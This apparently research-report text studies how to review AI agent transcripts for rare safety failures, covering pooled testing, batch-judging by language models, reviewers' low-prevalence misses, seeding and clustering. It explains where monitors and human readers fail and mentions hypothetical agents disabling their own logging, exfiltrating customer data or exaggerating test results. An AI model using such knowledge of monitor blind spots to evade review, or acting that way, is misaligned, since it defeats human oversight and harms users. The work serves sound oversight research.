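A pool verdict can lose sensitivity because harmless members hide the harmful one. In a blood test, for instance, mixing one infected sample with many clean ones may push the concentration below what the test can detect. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* credits the first model of this effect to Hwang.<br>

Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, studied groups in which a few defective items may escape notice, especially when the group is large. Each such mistake incurs a loss, and he calculated the pool size with the lowest expected cost under Dorfman's procedure. As Nambiar and colleagues give his formula, the sensitivity of a pool of k is

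S(k) = p / (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ), where m = kᵈ.

The exponent d measures dilution. At d = 0, there is no dilution and the sensitivity is 1. At d = 1, testing the pool works no better than testing one member chosen at random, because S(k) is the chance that a random member of a pool with at least one positive is itself positive. For rare failures, S(k) is close to 1/kᵈ, so a pool of 100 has a sensitivity of about 0.7 at d = 0.08 but only 0.1 at d = 0.5.

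Nambiar and colleagues found that this formula fits real measurements poorly. Later models start from the concentration in the pool. *Pooled Testing for HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Zenios and Wein, 1995) treats a pool's antibody concentration as the average of its members' concentrations. The test gives a continuous reading, but manufacturers chose the cutoff between positive and negative for single samples. *Pooled Testing for HIV Screening*, Wein and Zenios's paper on donated blood, reports that pooling could save a lot of money without making the test less accurate, but only if the rule for classifying a pool depends on its size. The procedures in use at the time had no such rule.

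How quickly sensitivity falls depends on how far a typical positive exceeds the detection limit. *Group Testing for COVID-19* (2020) applies a model developed for HIV and finds that a pool of 32 with one infected sample still has very high sensitivity. *Bayesian group testing with dilution effects* gives an example with dilution comparable to that in COVID-19 tests, where sensitivity to one positive is about 0.95 in a pool of ten and just under 0.80 in a pool of 50.

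Yang and Hong (2026), in *Bayesian Group Testing Regression with a Shape-Free Dilution Curve*, assume only that sensitivity never falls as the number of positives in a pool rises, and estimate the rest from test results instead of choosing a formula. They also warn that analysts who treat sensitivity as constant mistake missed positives for a lower infection rate. When failures are rare, almost every affected pool contains just one, so reviewers mainly need to know the sensitivity to a single failure.

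With text, dilution depends on how the reviewer reaches a verdict on the group. A 500-word summary of 45 transcripts has room for about eleven words on each, so it may leave out a subtle failure. But a blatant threat quoted in full may stand out in a group of any size.

### The best pool size when misses count

Suppose that text pools lose sensitivity as in the example from *Bayesian group testing with dilution effects*. For one failure in a pool of k, that model gives

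S(k) = 0.99 / (1 + 0.005(k − 1)).

The table applies it to the earlier joint reports, assuming a reader sensitivity of 0.8 and no false alarms. These reports take 0.2 reads per pool plus 0.005 reads per transcript.

| Pool size | Pool sensitivity | Total effort in reads | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 2,600 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1,680 | 7.2 |
| 45 | 0.81 | 1,310 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 1,360 | 5.3 |
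| 200 | 0.50 | 1,580 | 4.0 |

With perfect verdicts, pools of 100 took about 1,700 reads. Here they take 1,360, only because nobody opens the pools whose failures were missed. A team that minimised reading alone would therefore favour verdicts that miss more failures. Hwang's model avoids this by including a loss for each miss.

Let L be the number of full reads a developer would spend to avoid missing one failure at the pool stage. In small pools, each added transcript lowers the sensitivity by about h, here 0.005. The cost per transcript, including the loss, is then roughly

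a/k + b + pk(1 + hL),

which is lowest at k = √(a/p) / √(1 + hL). The first factor is the best size without dilution, about 45. If L is 1,000 reads, the second factor divides it by about 2.4, to 18, and the full formula gives 20. If L is 10,000, the best pools have only six or seven transcripts, and the review takes more than 3,400 reads.

A developer with a fixed budget can make the pools as small as the budget allows, without having to choose L. With 2,000 reads, that means pools of 15, and readers find 7.4 failures instead of the 6.5 they would find with pools of 45.

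### Language models that judge many items at once

Developers often put several texts into one prompt and ask a model for a verdict on each. This practice, called batch prompting, saves money because the instructions appear only once. It shows whether surrounding texts affect the model's judgement of each one, although it isn't pooling.

Few of these experiments concern harmful content. The most detailed one that does is *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), in which five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 social media comments for harm, both singly and in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the comments into new batches changed between 13% and 16% of the decisions. Trivial changes, such as renaming the labels or rewording the instructions, altered at most 6.5%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, reshuffling changed between 8% and 15%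 of the harm decisions.

Some models also became more lenient. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time but only 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches. Gemma-4 and Granite still ranked comments by harm about as well as before. Lowering the flagging threshold could therefore recover part of the loss, but not all of it, because many individual decisions had also changed.

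Verdicts change even in small batches. Across the harm task and a second task, grading students' short answers, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item verdict with five items per prompt, and 12% to 23% with fifty. A language model's errors have a different source from those in the laboratory formulas, under which four neighbours would hardly matter. The model reads the neighbouring texts and its own earlier verdicts before it writes the next one. To separate these influences, Xie and Alanwar edited partly written answers. Swapping in the earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%.

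An older study, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to label violent posts from an online forum in batches of 10 to 200, and also reports that batch size significantly affected the model's sensitivity. Xie and Alanwar cite this work as showing that GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches. However, harmful texts were common in both studies, so neither measures how often a model misses one failure among hundreds of harmless transcripts.

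Average results on other tasks look better. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), Pipal, Vogel and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any size, while GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), three Qwen3 models stayed fairly accurate with fewer than 16 news items or 8 maths problems per prompt, but got much worse with more.

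Batching can also improve accuracy. *SCBO* (2026) describes a system that predicts people's survey answers and groups related questions in the same prompt. It outperformed asking one question at a time at every batch size tested, and its accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash peaked at around 8 to 16 questions per batch. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), the most accurate prompts contained more than one text in more than half of the configurations tested with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

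Average accuracy can hide many changed decisions, though, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel each other out. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets only once, so their experiment couldn't show how much each verdict depended on its batch. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compares individual decisions about which studies to include in a review. Batching changed between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions. In one review, batching made 85 decisions worse and only 29 better, yet it improved the F2 score, which penalises missed studies more than wrongly included ones.

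Much of the difference between tasks probably comes from how hard the judgement is. When Xie and Alanwar's models rated reviews by stars, which was easy for them, reshuffling changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about whether a review was favourable. Batching is therefore riskiest for ambiguous transcripts, which most need careful judgement.

A model may also fail to return a usable answer. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the share of cases without any prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5% as prompts grew from 10 to 50 items, while the F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, stayed at 82% to 83%. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that with ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one task. In a separate test of batching, gpt-5.5 gave unusable responses for 68% of the items in a different task.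 A review system that treats a missing verdict as negative would miss any failures among these items.

Asking several questions about one text can also make a model's judgments worse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), models that judged several criteria at once were less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the smaller of the two models became more permissive. Pipal and colleagues found little loss with up to ten questions per prompt for seven of their eight models. Adding background text alone, up to a prompt length of about 5,700 tokens (words or parts of words), did not change accuracy in their test. That is weak evidence about pools of agent transcripts, where a model may have to find one passage that reveals a failure in an input many times longer.

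### What the remedies cost

Reviewers can make pools smaller, or they can lower the threshold for flagging a pool. In virus tests, the chemistry determines how far to lower it. The laboratory counts how many copying cycles it takes to detect the genetic material, and a pool with one infected member needs a fixed number of extra cycles for every tenfold increase in size. Nambiar and colleagues therefore allow that many more cycles before calling a pool negative. There is no such formula for text, so a developer would have to hide known failures in pools of different sizes and see which threshold catches them.

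A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If it raises the sensitivity of pools of 100 from 0.7 to 0.8 and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, readers find 0.8 more failures and read about 5,050 more transcripts. That is about 6,300 transcripts for each additional failure, still half as many as random reading would take.

Alternatively, reviewers can get a second verdict on negative pools. A failure is then missed at the pool stage only if both verdicts are wrong. If their errors are independent, sensitivity rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and readers find 7.3 failures instead of 5.6. The table compares this with other uses of repeated verdicts, assuming pools of 100, a sensitivity of 0.7, a false alarm rate of 5%, and independent errors.

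| Procedure | Pool verdicts | Full reads | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1,000 | 5,650 | 5.6 |
| Second verdict on negative pools | 1,940 | 10,560 | 7.3 |
| Second verdict on positive pools, opened only if both are positive | 1,060 | 740 | 3.9 |
| Majority of three verdicts | 3,000 | 1,500 | 6.3 |
| Two different pools per transcript, read only if both are positive | 2,000 | 320 | 3.9 |

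Retesting negative pools finds the most failures but almost doubles the reading, because the second round causes 47 more false alarms. If a pool verdict takes one full read, each additional failure found takes about 3,500 reads. Retesting positive pools lowers the sensitivity to 0.49, but it is the better choice when reads are limited to 2,000. It covers the entire stock in about 1,800 reads and finds 3.9 failures, whereas single verdicts would reach the limit after finding 1.7.

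*Boosting test-efficiency by pooled testing for SARS-CoV-2* analyses majority votes over repeated tests of the same pool. Majority votes over three verdicts reduce both misses and false alarms but require three times as many verdicts. That would suit a model reviewer, whose verdicts take no human reading time, if its errors were independent from one verdict to the next.

They usually aren't. A failure that is hard to recognise the first time tends to be hard the second time. When Xie and Alanwar had models grade each batch in nine different orders and took the majority vote, 52% to 60% of the changes between one set of batches and another remained. Even a vote over fifteen entirely different batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement with single-item verdicts. (Single-item verdicts aren't always right either. Where the two disagreed, the vote sometimes matched the human label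 more often.)

Putting each transcript into two different pools at least changes which transcripts it is grouped with. Nambiar and colleagues do this with virus samples, scoring each pool 0, 1 or 2 by signal strength. They clear a person whose two scores are 0 and 0, or 0 and 1, and retest anyone with two scores above 0. If a person's scores are 2 and 0, the researchers check whether anyone else in the pool that scored 2 has two scores above 0. If so, that other person probably explains the signal, and they clear the first person. At an infection rate of 2%, this method took 24% fewer tests than Dorfman's procedure, with a negligible rate of missed infections.

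Pools that overlap in a fixed pattern can also reveal mistakes. *Identification-detection group testing protocols for COVID-19 at high prevalence* describes designs that put every sample into the same number of pools. If each sample goes into two pools and only one pool in the group is positive, at least one verdict must be wrong, because a positive sample should make both of its pools positive. Reviewers could then recheck that group instead of retesting every negative pool.

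When a model gives the verdicts, the simplest remedy is to put one transcript in each prompt, as Xie and Alanwar recommend for ambiguous items. This adds little cost for long transcripts, because Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal price for reusing stored instructions with their recent models. With 5,000 tokens of instructions, separate prompts cost about 1.5% more than batches of 25 for 20,000-token transcripts, and more than twice as much for 50-token comments. These figures assume that instructions for the batches are charged at full price, and they exclude the model's answers and the initial cost of storing the instructions.

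## How people read long runs of harmless transcripts

Language models judge a text differently depending on what else is in the prompt, and people are similarly affected by what they have already read. After hundreds of harmless transcripts, they become less likely to report a failure. The calculations so far mostly assumed that human readers have a fixed sensitivity of 0.8, but actual sensitivity depends on how common failures are in the queue, and so on how reviewers put the queue together.

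Most of the evidence comes from people who inspect images, such as mammograms and luggage scans. How much of it applies to text depends on why people miss things.

### The prevalence effect

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed volunteers cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects and asked whether any object was a tool. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

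People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures how well someone can tell targets apart as d′, and how much evidence they demand as the criterion. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", but sensitivity as defined earlier falls when the criterion rises, even if d′ stays the same.)

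*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

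In most of these experiments, between 2% and 5% of items contained a target, and few went below 1%. A random queue from the running example has a failure rate of 0.01%, so any estimate of how people would read it is an extrapolation.

### Why people demand more evidence

A stricter criterion is reasonable if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, a reader should flag an item when

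P(evidence | failure) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 2, which means a reader can tell targets from other items fairly well. When half of the items are targets, the best criterion gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 16% each. If the reader keeps that criterion for 10,000 items with only 100 targets, they miss 16 targets and raise about 1,570 false alarms. With the best criterion for this lower rate of targets, they raise about five false alarms but miss 90 of the 100 targets.

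In safety review, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The original criterion is justified at a failure rate of 1% only if a miss is 99 times as bad, and at 0.01% only if it is about 10,000 times as bad. Some failures may well be that serious, but readers form their habits from what they see every day, and nearly all their suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that observers took less time to decide that a display contained no target as targets became rarer. It proposed that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need about each object and when they give up the search. This may not hold for every kind of search, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*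 attributes the effect in dynamic search to a threshold other than the one for quitting.

A reader can give up on a transcript early by skimming it. They might read the agent's closing summary closely and only glance at the hundreds of steps before it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are most dangerous when the agent oversells its work, because the summary is then the least reliable part of the transcript.

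Some misses in the laboratory are simply hasty. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 volunteers to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed:

| Displays with a tool | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
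| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Almost all corrections changed a "no" to a "yes". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key.

That explanation fits fast work better than slow work. The volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, but Fleck and Mitroff point out that people who read medical X-rays typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on each. A reviewer who clears a flagged chat every few seconds might press "harmless" by reflex, but one who reads a transcript for half an hour is unlikely to.

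### Experts at work

Radiologists are a better comparison for trained reviewers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months, so the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one session, where half the cases had cancer.

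The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in normal work and 12% in the special session. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were later found by all six readers and each of the other eight by at least one reader, so the signs were visible in every case.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the special session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but the opposite happened. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion, signal detection theory predicts a rate of about 10% in normal work. There were too few cases to show whether they were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in normal work.

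One kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game where players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those in less than 0.15%. A reviewer who regularly sees rude or deceptive answers may therefore still miss the first agent that disables its own logging.

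These results favour methods that raise the failure rate in what people read. In the example with pools of 100 and perfect pool verdicts, about 1% of the transcripts in opened pools are failures, compared with 0.01% in a random sample. If the pool verdicts have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the rate in opened pools drops to about 0.12%. False alarms from a pool or a monitor therefore use up reads and probably also make readers less likely to recognise the failures that reach them.

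### When readers become too strict

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading readers to count more cases as failures. In a study of prevalence-induced concept change by Levari and colleagues (2018), people classified coloured dots, faces that might look threatening, and proposals for experiments that might be unethical. As clear examples became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they had previously left out.

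Whether people become stricter or more lenient seems to depend partly on feedback. People who are told after every item whether they were right learn how rare targets are. In the meta-analysis, this kind of feedback increased the criterion shift by almost one standard deviation. Without feedback, people may take a long run of "no" answers as a sign that they are overlooking something. In some applied tasks, such as spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. But the effect can also occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received none and still missed 31% of the rare tools.

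Safety reviewers rarely find out which failures they missed, so experiments that give constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them. The effect probably also depends on what makes a failure hard to recognise. Looking for one stolen password in a long coding session resembles the image searches, so the main danger is that the reader stops too soon. Deciding whether an evasive answer counts as deception is more like judging the ethics of an experiment, and after many harmless transcripts a reader may start to flag answers that they would have passed a month earlier. This would raise the false alarm rate and make counts from different months hard to compare. Reviewers could check for this shift by putting some old borderline transcripts back in the queue and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

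### Time on task

The prevalence effect is different from fatigue. In a vigilance decrement, people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. The classic experiments on this used brief signals, which observers missed if their attention lapsed for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A transcript does too, so a distracted reader can go back.

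The largest test of whether readers tire over a long queue took place in English breast screening, where two people independently read every mammogram. They usually read a batch in the same order, so if detection declined along the way, both would be at their worst on the same women. In a randomised trial, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016) had the two readers go through half of the batches in opposite orders. If readers tired, each image would then have at least one fairly fresh reader, and the pair would find more cancers.

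The trial covered about 1.2 million mammograms and 360 readers, with a median batch of 35, according to AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?*. Reversing the reading order made no difference to cancer detection. HealthManagement (2016) reports that readers recalled 4.14% of women for further tests with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order, and disagreed about equally often. Individual readers recalled fewer women over about 40 mammograms but didn't find fewer cancers, according to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*. The researchers suggested that batches of up to 60 are likely to be beneficial, according to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*.

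These results don't contradict the prevalence effect. Cancer was equally rare with either reading order, so the trial could not show how many more cancers readers would have found if cancer had been common. It showed only that readers did not get worse within a batch.

They also apply to fairly short sessions. At 30 to 90 seconds per image, a batch of 35 takes between about 18 and 53 minutes. A safety reviewer who spends half an hour on each transcript would finish one or two in that time. The trial is therefore reassuring about an hour of short, similar chats, but it is little evidence about a full day of long agent runs. It also took place in a system with two readers per image, and NIHR Evidence limits its conclusions to such programmes.

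Code review is closer to reading agent transcripts, and the evidence there favours short sessions. A 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, covered about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more code to read, and SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. But the study didn't randomly assign reviewers to large or small reviews. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line, for instance because much of the code is repetitive, and we can't tell from the number of defects found how many the reviewers missed.

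The length of transcripts may matter more than their number. Two agent runs can contain more text than 200 chats, so it makes more sense to limit reading time than transcript count. A team could test this with its own records by randomising the order of each queue and checking whether reviewers flag fewer transcripts late in a session. This would show whether reviewers' behaviour changes, but not whether they miss more failures.

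### Stopping after the first find

A reader may also overlook a second problem after finding the first. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, which *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes as ending a search too early after the first finding. Unlike the prevalence effect, it occurs after the reader has already found something.

Suppose an agent copies a customer's data to an outside server and, 200 steps later, exaggerates its test results. A reviewer who notices the exaggeration may flag the transcript and move on. The count of failed transcripts will still be correct, but the reviewer will have missed the more serious failure. A reader who stops at the first bad transcript in an opened pool can likewise miss a worse one.

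Reviewers also miss things that nobody asked them to look for. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports that people in experiments missed targets more easily when they knew only the general category than when they knew exactly what to look for. "Anything harmful" is a very general category. A form with separate questions about deception, unauthorised access and sabotage gives reviewers more definite targets and requires them to continue after answering the first question, but it also makes each read longer.

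### Checking AI output

Physicians also miss many errors in AI-written text. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only a quarter to a third of them. Errors in such a small experiment have to be far more common than one in 10,000, so rarity can't be the main reason the physicians missed them. If safety reviewers had a sensitivity of 0.3 instead of 0.8, they would recognise about two of the seven failures in the opened pools instead of 5.6.

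This result is probably too pessimistic for a dedicated reviewer. A physician checks a draft so that it can be sent and has other work waiting, whereas a safety reviewer reads a transcript only to find out whether something went wrong. But the result suggests that 0.8 may be optimistic when the text is fluent and the error is a plausible detail.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, while language models were much worse at omissions. They gave models pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error, and checked whether the models scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge setups, the models did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was something left out. Guessing would give 50%. Human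 reading therefore adds most when the agent failed to do something it should have done.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how an AI reviewer reacts to a stated error rate. In the October 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up any figure with a tool. In the prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each uncorrected error as ten hours lost. On those terms, checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes and be worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

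The model nearly always checked every figure or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of its reviews, and at 10% or more, it did so in all of them.

Lijo then gave the model 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. The model checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. Warning it to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified but still looked nothing up.

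The model's behavior resembles that of human readers who stop early, but the cause is different. People learn how rare targets are by reading one item after another, and may also require more evidence before they count something as a target. The model checked each brief in a separate session, so it had no run of harmless briefs to learn from. It reacted only to the number in its prompt, and it corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it. The experiment doesn't show whether models have a prevalence effect of their own, because at a true rate of 2% the sample contained no errors.

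Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the expected failure rate out of the prompt and telling the model to check every item. If they state the rate and the time lost to checks and misses, they have to get these figures right. By Lijo's arithmetic, a 27-minute check at a failure rate of 0.01% is worthwhile only if a miss would waste more than 4,500 hours.

### Seeding the queue

Reviewers can make failures less rare by adding known examples, from earlier incidents or simulations, to the real transcripts. To improve attention, these seeded failures have to be common enough for readers to expect one. Seeds can also measure how many failures readers miss, which takes far fewer of them. Evans and colleagues added so few cancers to radiologists' cases that they expected no change in how the radiologists read.

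In laboratory tests, the way seeds are presented has affected how many targets people detect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection rose only when they inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

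Seeds can also be spread through the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with letter searches. Occasional trials with a known target, followed by feedback, reduced misses. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the seeded trials. This limits seeding in safety review, because reviewers can only seed failures they already know about, and practice on those may not help them recognise a new kind.

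Seeding also uses up reads. Suppose that a share s of the queue consists of seeds and that each false alarm requires a second full read. If the reader's false alarm rate is f, a budget of 2,000 reads covers

2,000 / (1/(1 − s) + f)

real transcripts. Without seeds, assume a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 2%. With seeds, assume that the false alarm rate rises to 5%. The table shows how high the sensitivity must then be for readers to find as many real failures as before.

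| Share of seeds | Real transcripts read | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,961 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 1,814 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1,722 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1,538 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 976 | impossible |

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the volunteers who couldn't correct their responses found 69% of the tools when 2% of displays contained one and 81% when 10% did. In a queue with 10% seeds, a gain of that size would only just offset the loss of the real transcripts that the seeds displace. Seeding half the queue can't offset the loss, because reviewers would have to find more than 100% of the failures in the real transcripts that remain. The table also leaves out the work of making seeds that reviewers can't recognise as fakes.

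Seeding makes more sense when reviewers will read the whole queue anyway. A team that reads 50 flagged transcripts a week can add five or six seeds for about 10% more work, without dropping any real transcripts. Seeds are unnecessary if one in ten transcripts in the monitor's queue is already a failure. A better monitor also raises the failure rate, and it does so with real failures that are worth finding.

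### Feedback, breaks and second readers

Readers learn what they missed from feedback on seeded transcripts, but feedback on every transcript would mostly confirm that harmless ones are harmless. The meta-analysis suggests that this kind of confirmation makes readers stricter about what they flag. Feedback summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect on that criterion, although all six results came from one publication. Readers should therefore get immediate feedback on seeded transcripts and none on routine clearances.

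Researchers have also given false feedback, such as telling people they had missed targets that were not there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both this and motivation reduced the effect. False feedback would be a poor idea in a long-term review team, because the reviewers would eventually notice and then have reason to doubt genuine reports of their mistakes.

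Breaks may help with fatigue, but they don't remove the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's program offered a break after every 200 displays, and they warned the volunteers against automatic "no" answers. Without the correction key, the volunteers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise fatigue, but they don't test how many more failures this would catch. Short sessions are a sensible precaution for long transcripts, but the mammography trial gives no reason to break up an hour of short transcripts.

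Changing the question looks more promising. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the object most similar to a target in every display, instead of saying whether a target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. Participants could no longer simply answer "no", because even a display without a target required them to search and choose an object.

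Reviewers could do the same by quoting the most suspicious passage in every transcript, then rating how serious it is. If this takes one minute of a half-hour read, it uses about 3% of the review time, less than a modest number of seeds would. A second person can check the quotations quickly. The method still needs to be tested on text, where the most suspicious passage may be much harder to identify than the most tool-like object.

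Results from language models give some indirect support for asking more specific questions. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and check whether each appeared in the note, it detected some of the omissions that general questions had missed. The best single prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with an error and 6.2% of the correct ones. This is far from reliable, and a model's difficulty with omissions may have little to do with human attention.

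A second reader can catch failures that the first overlooked through a lapse of attention. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost completely at random but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second reader should therefore help most with obvious failures and least with subtle ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to a single reader's work did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

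Reading every transcript twice halves how many transcripts a fixed number of reads can cover. Suppose a second reading raised sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.91, as a second verdict on a pool does when its errors are independent of the first. Two people reading the same random sample would still find only about 65% as many failures as two people reading different transcripts. A second reader becomes worthwhile once a monitor or pooling has narrowed the queue enough for one person to finish it with reads to spare.

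## Grouping by similarity or source

Unlike a pool or a queue, which can hold any transcripts, a cluster holds transcripts that have something in common, and comparing them can reveal a failure that none of them shows alone. For example, a user's request that an agent click a button on a web page could be a routine test, and a careful reader would pass it. But 400 such requests from one account, all for the same advertisement, are probably click fraud. A random sample of 2,000 from 100,000 transcripts would include about eight of them, scattered among everything else, and the reader would pass all eight.

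Sorting transcripts into clusters does not by itself find failures. Suppose that all ten failures in the running example come from one user, and that each of 2,000 users has 50 transcripts. Reading one random transcript per user uses the whole budget and has a 20% chance of finding a failure, barely better than the 18% for a plain random sample. If reviewers knew which user to look at, 12 reads would give them a 95% chance. The benefit of clustering therefore depends heavily on what reviewers can learn about a cluster before they read it.

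### Clio: a map of topics

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio* (2024), describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task that the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
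3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of several centres, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and up to thousands of narrow ones below.

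An analyst using Clio sees a map and a tree of titles, and can colour the map by language, growth or safety classifier scores. For privacy, Clio normally deletes clusters that come from too few accounts. Anthropic's safety staff switch this rule off, and a few of them can open the conversations and trace them to accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running the models costs less than $50 for 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, sorted into 1,000 clusters. At ten seconds per title, a person could read every cluster title in under three hours, about the time it takes to read six transcripts in full at half an hour each. Agent runs can be hundreds of times longer than these conversations, and the cost of summarising them grows with their length.

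Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Because Clio compares meanings, it also grouped requests worded differently enough to evade a simple text search.

Clusters can also reveal a monitor's recurring mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Seeing the same mistake throughout a cluster helps developers recognize it as a fault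 they can fix rather than a chance error.

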